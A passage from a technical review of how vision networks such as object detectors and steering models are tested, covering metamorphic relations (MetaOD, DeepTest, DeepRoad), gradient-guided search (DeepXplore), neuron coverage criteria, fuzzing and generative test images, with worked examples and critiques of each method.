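3. It pastes the object near an existing one, without overlapping anything.
4. It runs the detector on the new image and removes the box for the pasted object from the output.
5. It compares the remaining boxes with the detector's output for the original photograph.

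If d(i) is the output for the original image i, d(i′) is the output for the new image, and (b, l, c) is the box, label and confidence of the pasted object, the relation is

mAP( d(i), d(i′) − {(b, l, c)} ) = 100%.

The calculation treats d(i) as the true labels. Wang and Su use mAP rather than exact equality because mAP tolerates small shifts in a box's position.

In the street image described earlier, a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 reports the car (0.94) and the cyclist (0.71). Suppose MetaOD pastes a second car beside the cyclist, and the scores become 0.93 for the original car, 0.90 for the pasted car and 0.46 for the cyclist. The cyclist's score is now below the threshold, so only the original car is left after MetaOD removes the pasted car's box. Average precision is 100% for cars and 0% for cyclists, so the mAP is 50% and MetaOD reports an error.

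The half-hidden pedestrian doesn't affect the result, because the detector missed it both times. The rule can also fail to flag a new false box. If the second output had contained a box for a nonexistent car with a confidence of 0.6, the average precision for cars would still have been 100%, because the real car ranks above it.

Wang and Su tested four commercial services, from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four publicly available detectors. Of 292,206 images, 38,345 (13.1%) produced an error, and the rate for individual detectors ranged from 10.5% to 15.6%. In a preliminary trial with 50 photographs, pasting an object close to an existing one caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for random positions.

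The 38,345 failing images represent far fewer separate weaknesses in the detectors. MetaOD made them all from 500 background photographs, so each detector failed on an average of almost ten versions of each photograph. Some of the failing images are near-duplicates because MetaOD moves an object that has caused an error towards the centre of the scene and keeps the new positions that still cause an error. This step produced 9,386 of them.

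The researchers checked about 800 failures by hand, and all were recognition failures, with no wrong labels or badly placed boxes. Such errors may still be common, because a detector that always mislabels an object, or always misplaces its box, satisfies the relation.

They also used the failures for training. They first trained a small detector on 900 driving photographs, then continued training it in three ways and tested each version on 100 other photographs:

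| Images used in the extra training | mAP |
|---|---|
| The same 900 photographs | 9.3 |
| The photographs plus 900 pasted images that had caused errors | 10.5 |
| The photographs plus 900 pasted images not checked for errors | 8.6 |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare because both versions had the same number of extra images. They suggest that choosing images that cause errors helps more than simply adding pasted ones. But a difference of 1.9 points on 100 photographs is weak evidence, and all three scores are very low.

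### When the insertion rule is wrong

MetaOD's rule assumes that the original output is right. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.4 and the detector also reports the poster in the street image as a pedestrian, with a score of 0.41. If pasting a car into the image lowers that score to 0.38, the false pedestrian disappears and MetaOD reports an error, although the output has improved. A violation shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one. *Metamorphic Testing of Image Captioning Systems via Image-Level Reduction* (2023) found real cases in which an image captioning system was wrong about the original image. In one, the original image's caption left out a chair that the changed image's caption mentioned.

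The edges left by pasting may also disturb the detector, as in the elephant experiment. Wang and Su compared the patterns of edges in the original and pasted images and found that they overlapped by 98% to 99%. This is only weak evidence that the pasted edges are harmless, because most of each image had not changed. Pasting a patch of plain road at the same position would better separate the effect of the object from the effect of pasting.

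Pasting an object into an image can justify a change in the detector's confidence even when the paste is flawless. Suppose a detector gives a blurred shape a 55% chance of being a boat, and the tester pastes a car beside it. If cars appear half as often beside boats as beside the other things the shape might be, the chance of a boat falls to 38%. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector drops the box and breaks the rule, even though the lower confidence is correct given the car. If the shape is a boat, the detector has still missed it, but the tester can't tell that from the violation alone.

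A looser rule avoids some false alarms. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts changes in confidence and box position into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only moderate and large changes as violations. Experts who know how much variation the robot can tolerate set the limits. *SETA* (2026) checks overlap and label separately for each object, which shows the tester where the output changed.

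Another option is to discard doubtful images. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) tests detectors that combine sensor data from several vehicles. After adding or moving an object, it keeps the scene only if at least one vehicle's detector, working alone, finds that object. This removes badly made scenes but also every scene in which all the vehicles miss a realistic object, and those scenes may be the most dangerous.

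### Changed weather and steering angles

Researchers had already used similar relations on networks that steer a car from camera images. These networks return a single steering angle, so their outputs are easier to compare than lists of boxes.

*DeepTest* (2017) presents a tool that blurs, brightens, shifts and rotates photographs and adds artificial fog or rain. Such changes, if they are small, should leave the steering angle nearly the same. Requiring exactly the same angle would raise many false alarms, because a car can safely take the same road at slightly different angles. The tool therefore accepts an output if

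(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θ̂ is the human label for the original photograph, θₜ is the network's angle for the changed one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original photographs. This needs a label for each original, but none for the thousands of changed versions.

With λ = 5, the tool reported 6,339 errors in three networks from a public driving competition, and 4,112 of these came from one network's response to fog. The number of reported errors depends heavily on λ. For rain, it falls from 6,133 at λ = 1 to 63 at λ = 10. For one of the networks, λ = 5 allows the steering angle to deviate by about 14 degrees, in a car whose maximum steering angle is 25 degrees.

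Some changes to an image also alter the right answer. Rotating a photograph by 30 degrees, for example, may call for a different steering angle. For simple changes such as rotation, the researchers therefore counted errors only if the network's average error on the changed images stayed close to its error on the originals. This reduces false alarms but excludes any change that the network consistently handles badly, which could be a serious weakness.

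Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's fog and rain look artificial, which makes it hard to tell whether a network or the test is at fault. For DeepRoad, they trained a generative network on YouTube footage and used it to turn sunny road scenes into snowy or rainy ones. They then compared each steering network's angles for the two versions, without using labels. The table shows how many images produced a difference above 10 or 40 degrees:

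| Steering network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's output seems to have broken down completely in the rain, since every difference above 10 degrees was also above 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because Autumn does not use earlier frames to steady its predictions. Another possible explanation is that DeepRoad changes each frame separately, while Autumn works from the apparent motion between frames. If the added rain or snow jumps from one frame to the next, Autumn receives motion that never happened, and the test itself causes some of the reported errors.

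### Random points in lidar data

Testers of Baidu's driving system Apollo found a relation that is easier to defend. Apollo looks for obstacles in lidar data after discarding all points outside a region of interest, which covers the road and its junctions. Adding points outside that region should therefore not make any obstacle on the road disappear. If O is the set of obstacles found in the original data and O′ the set found after adding points, the relation is O ⊆ O′.

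The testers scattered points at random outside the region in recorded frames, most of which already contained more than 100,000 points. They used 1,000 frames for each number of added points and counted how often Apollo found fewer obstacles than before:

| Points added | Frames with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

In one frame, adding ten points made a pedestrian disappear from the output. The testers reported the problem to Baidu in March 2018, and Baidu's perception team confirmed it.

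Comparing only the number of obstacles can miss errors, because losing a pedestrian and gaining a false obstacle leaves the total unchanged. But some of the lost obstacles may themselves have been false. The test also left out the part of Apollo that tracks obstacles from frame to frame, so an obstacle that disappears for a single frame might not affect how the car drives.

Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in Baidu Apollo's camera software, which detected obstacles inconsistently when the brightness changed in parts of a scene (*Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*).

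### Newer relations

*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests traffic-light detectors with two families of relations between the outputs for an original image and an altered one. Adding snow, blur or glare should leave the output unchanged, whereas turning a red light green should change the reported colour. The colour tests catch errors that the others cannot, such as a detector that labels every light green, which passes the snow, blur and glare tests. But a detector that always swaps red and green passes both kinds of test, as Khanbayov and Kurban's theory predicts.

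Lu and colleagues applied 12 kinds of change to two collections of labelled photographs. The mAP of four detectors fell by 39.8% on average. The drop ranged from 17.1% when they made the lights smaller to 63.9% when they rotated them. They scored the detectors against the human labels, adjusted for each change, so the result does not depend on the detectors' original outputs being right. Graduate students judged 27.9% of the images they inspected to be unnatural, and the scores fell less without those images, so the size of the drop depends partly on image quality.

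Video allows other relations. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example that a system should recognise the same objects whether a video runs forwards or backwards. This rule is reasonable for a detector that treats each frame separately, but a tracker, which links objects across frames, may break it without being wrong. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the tracker has no earlier view of them, but in the reversed video it sees them clearly first and can keep following them as they disappear behind the van.

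*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) uses a search to choose which changes to apply. For the model BLIP, resizing the image was often enough to cause a violation, with a violation rate of 38.1% under the search and 2.9% under random selection. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, most violations required a combination of changes, usually resizing and a contrast adjustment.

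### How many alarms are false

People must inspect the reported errors to learn how often these rules raise false alarms, and the results vary widely. DeepTest reported 6,339 errors, of which the paper's own manual check judged 130 (2%) to be false. The paper calls this judgement subjective, and its rule had the advantage of using human labels and a wide tolerance. In the tests of image captioning, usually 80% to 95% of the reported violations were real. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that only 62% of 967 violations were real for models that process text. The most common cause of false alarms there was that the test had changed the input incorrectly.

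None of these figures comes from an object detector. Wang and Su inspected about 800 of MetaOD's reports but give no false-alarm rate.

The share of false alarms also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a check catches 53.6% of errors and flags 14% of correct outputs, the rates that Khanbayov and Kurban measured on charts. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the check raises about 107 true alarms and 112 false ones. If only 20 are wrong, it raises about 11 true alarms and 137 false ones, so someone has to inspect almost 14 reports to find one real error. A tester can improve this ratio by focusing on conditions where the detector often fails, or by loosening the rule, though it will then catch fewer errors.

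## Searching with the network's own gradients and activations

Testers can paste an object into an image or add fog to it without knowing how the network works inside. If they have the network's weights, they can also use what software engineers call white-box testing. They can calculate which changes to an image will push the output towards an error, or record which neurons (the network's basic computing units) respond to the test images and look for images that make the remaining neurons respond.

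In 2017, DeepXplore used gradients to search for inputs that caused errors and activated more neurons. Pei and colleagues used it on image classifiers, steering networks and malware detectors, but not on object detectors. Later experiments confirmed that gradients are an efficient way to find errors, but most showed little benefit from activating more neurons.

### How DeepXplore changes an image

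During training, the computer calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The list of these effects is called the gradient. DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower a chosen number.

DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task, because it uses differential testing to decide that an output is wrong. It starts from a seed image (an existing image, which needs no label) that all the networks assign to the same class c. It then picks one network j at random and tries to increase

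Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c],

where Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence that image x belongs to class c. This number rises when network j loses confidence in the original class while the other networks keep theirs. The constant λ₁ sets the balance between the two.

Pei and colleagues also wanted the search to reach parts of the network that earlier test images had not used. They added the output fₙ(x) of a neuron n that no test image has activated so far, which gives the joint objective

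Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x).

The search then runs as follows:

1. Take a seed image, note its class and pick network j.
2. Pick a neuron that is still inactive.
3. Calculate the gradient of the joint objective with respect to the pixels.
4. Adjust the gradient so that the change stays within the allowed kind, and add a multiple of it to the image.
5. If network j now disagrees with the others, save the image and record which neurons it activated. Otherwise go back to step 2.
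6. Continue with the next seed until the test images have activated the desired share of neurons.

Suppose three classifiers label a picture "truck" with confidences of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85, and DeepXplore picks the third. With λ₁ = 1 and an inactive neuron at 0, the objective is 0.90 + 0.88 − 0.85 = 0.93. A few steps later, the confidences are 0.82, 0.79 and 0.38, and the neuron's output is 0.5. With λ₂ = 0.1, the objective is 0.82 + 0.79 − 0.38 + 0.05 = 1.28. All three confidences have fallen, but the third has fallen far more than the others. If the third classifier now gives "bus" a confidence above 0.38, DeepXplore has found a disagreement.

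The search is slower when the networks are alike. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of digit classifiers whose training sets of 60,000 images largely overlapped. When the sets differed by one image, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When they differed by 100 images, it found one after 616 steps on average, and when they differed by 10,000, after 257.

### Limits on the changes

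If the search could change every pixel separately, it would produce the kind of adversarial image that a camera almost never records. DeepXplore therefore allows only three kinds of change to images:

- **Lighting.** Every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same amount.
- **One rectangle.** Only the pixels inside one small rectangle change, as if something were covering part of the lens.
- **Many small patches.** Small squares at several positions become darker, like dirt on the lens.

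In one example, a steering network correctly turned left on a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the same image was slightly darker. Limiting how the search can alter an image makes the changes more plausible, but does not guarantee that a person would still recognise the object.

The lighting rule allows only one number to vary, so the gradient determines only whether the image gets brighter or darker. A tester could get much the same result by trying every brightness level. Pei and colleagues used the other two rules to produce example pictures but ran all their other image experiments with the lighting rule alone. Their main image results therefore show how networks respond to brightness and give little evidence of how well the method searches a larger space.

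### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how thorough their tests are by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run. Code coverage is a poor measure for neural networks, because almost every input runs the same code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran all the code for every network they tested.

They proposed neuron coverage instead. For a set of test inputs T, a network with N neurons and an activation threshold t, it is

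NC(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / N.

The formula printed in the paper requires every input to activate the neuron, but the accompanying text and later papers make clear that one input is enough.

Suppose a network has eight neurons and the threshold is 0. If a picture of a car activates five of them, coverage is 5/8. If a second picture activates four neurons, two of which the car did not activate, coverage rises to 7/8. In tests with a threshold of 0.75, the ten random inputs that ran all the code activated at most 33.1% of the neurons in any of the networks tested, and 0.3% to 1.5% in three large classifiers of everyday photographs.

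The measure is based on the assumption that different neurons respond to different features, so an image that activates new neurons tests something new. Pei and colleagues offer some evidence for this from a digit classifier with 268 neurons, of which each image activated about 84. Two images shared 74 active neurons on average if they showed the same digit and 46 if they showed different digits. Activations therefore depend on what the image shows, but an image that activates a new neuron is not necessarily more likely to reveal an error.

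### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons. They gave DeepXplore 2,000 seeds for each network, and it found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per network that caused a disagreement. For the three classifiers of everyday photographs, almost every seed led to a disagreement. On average, DeepXplore took about a second on a laptop to find an input that revealed an error. Its inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial ones.

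The researchers then added 100 of the generated images to the training data of three small digit classifiers, labeling each image by the networks' majority vote, which can be wrong. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images, a modest gain on an easy task.

They also checked what the coverage term contributes by running DeepXplore on digits with and without it:

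| Run | Disagreements without the term | Disagreements with it | Coverage without | Coverage with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14% and raised coverage by only about one percentage point. Pei and colleagues argue that the loss is worthwhile because the images became more diverse, and they rightly point out that many failures can have the same cause. But they measured diversity by how much each new image differed from its seed. Under the lighting rule, a larger difference mostly means a larger change in brightness, so the experiment does not show that the coverage term led to more varied errors.

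### Finer measures

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured how much of each network its standard test set covers. The table shows the results for a digit classifier (LeNet-1) and a classifier of small colour photographs (ResNet20):

| Threshold | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
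| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 61.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.75 | 23.8% | 14.0% |

A developer could judge the same ResNet20 test set complete at an activation threshold of 0.5 and badly lacking at 0.75. At low thresholds, neuron coverage also reaches its maximum too soon to guide a search. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a finding that 25 random images activated nearly every neuron of a digit classifier.

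DeepGauge is a set of finer criteria that measure how strongly a neuron responds. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) gives the definitions. The tester first runs the training images through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output. One criterion, k-multisection coverage, divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many the test images reach. Another, boundary coverage, counts how often the test images push a neuron below its lowest or above its highest training output.

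Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training images, and four test images produce outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. If that range is divided into five equal sections, the test outputs fall in two of them, 0 to 2 and 2 to 4, so multisection coverage for this neuron is 2/5. One output, 12, lies above the range and none lies below it, so boundary coverage is 1/2. The network's score combines all its neurons in this way.

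Boundary coverage looks more useful for rare inputs, since it increases only when a neuron's activation falls outside its range in training. Usman and colleagues found that standard test sets reached less than 6% boundary coverage on all five networks they tested, as expected if the test images resemble the training images. The same test sets reached between 85% and 99% multisection coverage, with ten sections, on the four image classifiers. However, an unusually strong response does not necessarily mean that the network has made an error.

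DeepGauge also counts patterns, which are combinations of the most active neurons across all layers. Yan and colleagues found that this count grew almost in proportion to the number of images, whether ordinary or adversarial, so it seems to add little useful information beyond the number of images tested.

### Surprise adequacy

Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo proposed surprise adequacy in 2019. It treats the outputs of a group of neurons as a point in space and measures how far a test image's point is from those of the training images. They argue that a good test should be surprising, but not so surprising that it is unrelated to the task.

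One version estimates the density f of training points around the test image's point, and defines surprise as −log f. The fewer training images cause similar activations, the higher the value. Another version compares two distances. The tester finds the nearest training image of the class that the network predicted, and then the training image of any other class that is nearest to that one. Surprise is

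d(test image, nearest image of the predicted class) / d(that image, nearest image of another class).

A test image that the network labels "truck" has a surprise of 6/8 = 0.75 if its distance to the nearest training truck is 6 and that truck's distance to the nearest bus is 8. A high value suggests that the image is far from known trucks compared with the gap between trucks and other classes.

The tester computes a coverage score by dividing the range of surprise values into equal intervals and finding the fraction that contain at least one test image. If the range from 0 to 2 is divided into four intervals, images with values of 0.3, 0.75, 0.9 and 1.8 fall into three of them, so the coverage is 75%. A test set therefore scores well only if it includes both ordinary and unusual images.

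### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing is a common way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of randomly altered inputs. The coverage-guided form keeps any altered input that makes the program do something new, and alters it further. For an image classifier it works like this:

1. Fill a queue with seed images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Choose an image from the queue.
3. Change it at random, for example by blurring or rotating it.
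4. Run the network and record its output and activations.
5. If the output is wrong, save the image as a failure.
6. If the output is right but the activations add coverage, put the image in the queue.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

Step 6 lets changes build up. A slightly rotated image of a truck may cause no error, but if it adds coverage, the fuzzer can later rotate it further or darken it. Unlike DeepXplore, a fuzzer does not need gradients, so it can use any change to the image that a program can make.

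Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz treats an image as new if its activations lie more than a set distance from those of every earlier image. Comparing only the activations of the last layer or the one before it is often enough. The tool selects recent additions to the queue more often, on the theory that they are more likely to lead to something new.

Odena and Goodfellow tested TensorFuzz on a digit classifier with 98% accuracy whose code they had deliberately written badly, so that some inputs could make a calculation return "not a number". None of the images in the standard digit collection triggered the fault, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did. This is a good demonstration of finding a rare failure, and it avoids the oracle problem because "not a number" is always wrong. But the fault is a programming error, and finding one is different from finding a truck that the network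 fails to recognise.

DeepHunter uses DeepGauge's criteria and a wider range of changes, including contrast, blur, scaling and rotation. It discards a changed image if any pixel has changed too much. To spread the changes across more images, it lowers the probability of choosing an image each time it changes that image. The probability is 1 − g/γ until it reaches a fixed minimum, where g is the number of times DeepHunter has changed the image and γ is a constant. With γ = 20, the probability falls from 1 to 0.75 after five changes.

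### Does higher coverage find more errors?

The argument for coverage comes from ordinary software, where programmers write different lines of code for different functions, so running a new line usually tests something new. Yan and colleagues point out that a network's behaviour is continuous, and that its function may depend on the whole pattern of activations rather than on whether single neurons are on or off.

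Early evidence for coverage came largely from adversarial images, which cause many errors and also tend to raise coverage. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that the errors were more likely to come from the adversarial search than from the high coverage. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial images turned up throughout the small regions into which the criteria divide a network's behaviour, while natural images were sparse. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that improving coverage did not make networks more robust.

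In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) varied neuron coverage directly. They added a term to two standard methods of making adversarial images. This term spreads activity more evenly over the neurons, which raises coverage. By changing the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for six classifiers and two steering networks. They then calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of images that caused an error, one for each combination of network, method and threshold.

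Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive. Overall, 36% were positive, 52% were negative, and the rest showed no relationship. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, as judged by two automatic scores of image quality. Of the 64 results on naturalness, 44 showed this pattern and only one strongly supported coverage. Some classes also activate more neurons than others, so raising coverage pushed the networks' answers towards those classes.

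Coverage does not seem to reliably predict how many errors a test set will find. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that test sets with higher coverage detect fewer defects, but their correlations are mixed. For one classifier, ResNet56, five of the eight correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6, while for another, DenseNet121, one was −0.83. The average share of images that caused an error did fall from 65% without the added term to 35% at its highest weight. But any second goal would compete with the search for errors, so this drop alone is weak evidence about coverage.

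Yan and colleagues tested whether retraining networks on images that raise coverage improves them. For each of eight classifiers, they enlarged the training set in ten steps, each time adding the 250 adversarial images that raised coverage most and then retraining the network. Coverage rose steadily, but none of their 11 measures of robustness improved steadily with it, and most correlations were weak.

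They also compared DeepHunter with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient in small steps and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. Each method generated 1,000 images per classifier. Depending on the classifier, 62% to 94% of DeepHunter's images caused errors, compared with 89% to 100% of PGD's. DeepHunter caused more errors than PGD on only one of the eight classifiers.

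PGD also made much smaller changes to individual pixels, but this comparison is unfair to DeepHunter. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that rotating a picture changes many pixel values a great deal without changing what it shows. A rotated image is also far more likely to occur in practice than a PGD image. A method that finds fewer errors could still be better for rare inputs if the images that cause those errors are more realistic.

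In another experiment, which is harder to rebut, they changed the gradient attack to also limit any change in coverage, and it still caused errors almost every time. Errors are therefore easy to find without increasing coverage, and a test set with full coverage can miss a great many of them.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with a larger network and a collection of higher-resolution images, for a total of nine classifiers. They confirmed the main results and added a more direct test, retraining some networks on the DeepHunter images that raised coverage and others on the images that did not. The two groups of networks did not differ significantly in quality, although the first should have done better if coverage identified the more valuable images.

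Both studies found that retraining a network on one kind of error mostly repairs errors of that kind. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, networks retrained on coverage-guided images still failed on nearly every PGD image, and retraining on PGD images repaired few of the errors that coverage-guided testing had found. Yan and colleagues attributed this to how the two methods change images, since DeepHunter can rotate and blur them while PGD only adjusts pixel values. But when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to adjusting pixel values, training on gradient-based attacks still did not repair the errors DeepHunter found.

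### A newer criterion and its critics

Most of these studies count adversarial images as the errors to find, and such images exist close to almost any image. A coverage criterion that doesn't help find them might still help a tester cover a wider range of situations. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a test set made up only of extreme cases may reveal many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves ordinary cases untested. This is a reasonable defence of coverage as a measure of breadth, but accepting it means giving up the original claim that higher coverage means finding more errors.

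Other researchers have tried to design a better criterion. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no threshold and considers how neurons vary together. For a layer l with m neurons, it is

NLCₗ = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of the outputs of neurons i and j over the test set, or the variance if i and j are the same neuron. The score for the network is the sum over its layers. In their experiments, NLC did better than earlier criteria both at judging test sets and at guiding the search for new tests.

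Kim and colleagues object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose a neuron outputs +10 for one image and −10 for another, giving a variance of 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything that the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring new images that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it stays at 100 if the images with +5 and −5 come last, but is 62.5 if they come first, because all four images then count. In the reviewers' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

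NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing. And because it sums over all the layers, one layer with large outputs can dominate the score. Kim and colleagues found that this happened in practice.

Kim and colleagues are less convincing when they criticise how Yuan and colleagues tested NLC. In one test, Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 different photographs should score higher than 10,000 or even 100,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs. Kim and colleagues reply that the noisy copies may produce varied responses in the network. That may be true, but the copies contain no new situations, and a tester looking for rare inputs needs a measure that reflects this. Two of the reviewers, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped to invent surprise adequacy, a rival criterion, but their mathematical objections to NLC hold regardless.

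The reviewers accept that NLC could still help guide a program that generates tests. They also mention input domain coverage, which ignores neurons and measures how many combinations of image features a test set contains, and they report that it correlates strongly with finding faults. This measure suits the problem of rare combinations better, because a tester can check directly whether the set includes a cyclist in the rain at dusk.

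### Fuzzing in 2026

Researchers continue to develop coverage-guided fuzzing despite these doubts. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven criteria and three seed-selection rules on classifiers of digits, house numbers, German traffic signs and small photographs. The image changes included fog, rain, motion blur and different lighting. Each of the 84 combinations ran for up to 15,000 rounds.

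The criteria differed little in their results but greatly in running time. The fastest, which measures how far images lie from the centre of their class in the network's last layer, took 128 minutes on average. Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and multisection coverage took more than two days. Because seven such different measures guided the search about equally well, the random changes to the images may account for most of the results. Testing this would require comparing the criteria with the same fuzzer run without any coverage rule.

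The rule for choosing seeds mattered more. With TensorFuzz's rule, only 7% of the seeds led to a failure, because the fuzzer kept returning to recent additions to the queue. DeepHunter's rule raised this to 65%, and Vekariya and colleagues reached 78% by limiting how often the fuzzer could use images descended from the same seed. The percentage is important for rare inputs. If a test set contains ten pictures of half-hidden pedestrians and a random 7% of seeds lead to failures, on average fewer than one of those ten will.

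Retraining on the failures raised accuracy on new fuzzed images by an average of 77.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the original test sets by 0.4 points. But the new images were made with the same kinds of changes as the training images, and the benefits of retraining were narrow in the earlier studies, so the gain may not extend to other rare inputs.

### Applying these methods to detectors

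All of this evidence comes from networks with simpler outputs than a detector's, so the results for detectors could differ. Yan, Yang, Vekariya and their colleagues tested only classifiers, and Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested steering networks. Usman and colleagues included a network that estimates an aircraft's position from images of a runway, but it returns two numbers, not a list of boxes.

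Gradient search should be the easier part to transfer. A detector calculates the confidence of each box from the pixels, so a tester can use that confidence in DeepXplore's objective in place of the confidence for a class. In the street image described earlier, the search would try to lower one detector's score for the cyclist from 0.71 to below 0.5 while other detectors still found the cyclist. The tester would have to match boxes across the detectors again after every step. Some detectors also remove surplus boxes in a clean-up step, which makes the search harder because a tiny change in the image can suddenly change which box is kept. Like any comparison between models, the search can't reveal a pedestrian that all the detectors miss.

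A more basic problem with coverage is deciding what to count as a neuron. Pei and colleagues report 1,560 neurons for a steering network called DAVE-2, while Harel-Canada and colleagues report 82,669 for their version. The counts probably differ mainly because such networks apply the same small filter at every position in the image, and one can count the filter either once or once per position. If a filter that responds to pedestrians is counted once, one pedestrian anywhere in the image may be enough to cover it, but if it is counted at each position, the tests need a pedestrian at every position to cover it completely. Detectors have to find objects anywhere in an image, so this choice could greatly change their coverage scores.

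A street image also contains many objects, and each activates its own set of neurons. A high coverage score therefore doesn't show that the detector found a particular object, such as the pedestrian behind the van. A shop sign could raise coverage even if the detector missed every rare object in the scene.

Both methods also require access to the network's internals. DeepXplore needs gradients, which commercial detection services do not normally provide. MetaOD needs only a detector's outputs, so Wang and Su could use it to test four of these services.

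A developer with access to the network can check whether coverage is worth the computing time by repeating Yang and colleagues' comparison on a detector. The developer generates altered street images, separates those that raise coverage from those that don't, and retrains one copy of the detector on each group. If the copy retrained on the coverage-raising images finds no more of the rare objects in a separate set of labelled photographs than the other copy does, the coverage score is not helping to choose better tests.

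## Generating test images with generative models

Changing the pixels of a street photograph can darken or blur it, but works poorly for adding an overturned truck. A generative model learns from a collection of images how to make new ones like them, so it can produce scenes that nobody has photographed. A tester can then search these images for ones on which the system under test fails. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers, and the detector results described here all date from 2026.

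### Why the search uses a latent space

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and almost every list of that length looks like static. A search that can change each number freely also tends to produce static, because its score does not measure whether the image looks like a real object.

A generative model gives the tester a different list of numbers to search. One type, the variational autoencoder (VAE), consists of an encoder network, which compresses an image into a list of numbers called its latent vector, and a decoder network, which turns that vector back into an image. The two networks are trained to reproduce the training images and to keep the latent vectors close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. As a result, most vectors drawn from that distribution decode to images that resemble the training images, and a small step in this latent space might tilt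 a digit or thicken its strokes.

*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) compares the same search run on pixels and on latent vectors, with the goal of finding an image with a chosen level of surprise adequacy. Both searches came about equally close to that level, but the pixel search produced an image with no visible structure, while the latent search produced something like a handwritten digit. The latent vector had 400 numbers, about half as many as the image, so the improvement probably came more from the decoder's training than from the smaller search space.

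VAEs have trouble generating detailed photographs. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) could not adapt SINVAD's VAE to 300 × 300 colour images from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. A generative adversarial network (GAN) often produces more realistic images. It has a generator that turns latent vectors into images, and a second network that is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator is trained against this second network.

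### Mixing two classes

Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, present Mimicry, which uses a GAN called StyleGAN. StyleGAN splits its latent vector into layers. The early layers mostly control shape and perspective, the middle ones texture and the last ones colour. Mimicry works as follows:

1. Generate an image that the classifier labels correctly, such as a car.
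2. Find the classifier's second most likely class for it, such as "truck", and generate an image of that class.
3. Mix the two latent vectors, using a separate weight κ for each layer: w′ = κ·w(car) + (1 − κ)·w(truck).
4. Adjust the weights until the classifier is about equally confident in both classes.

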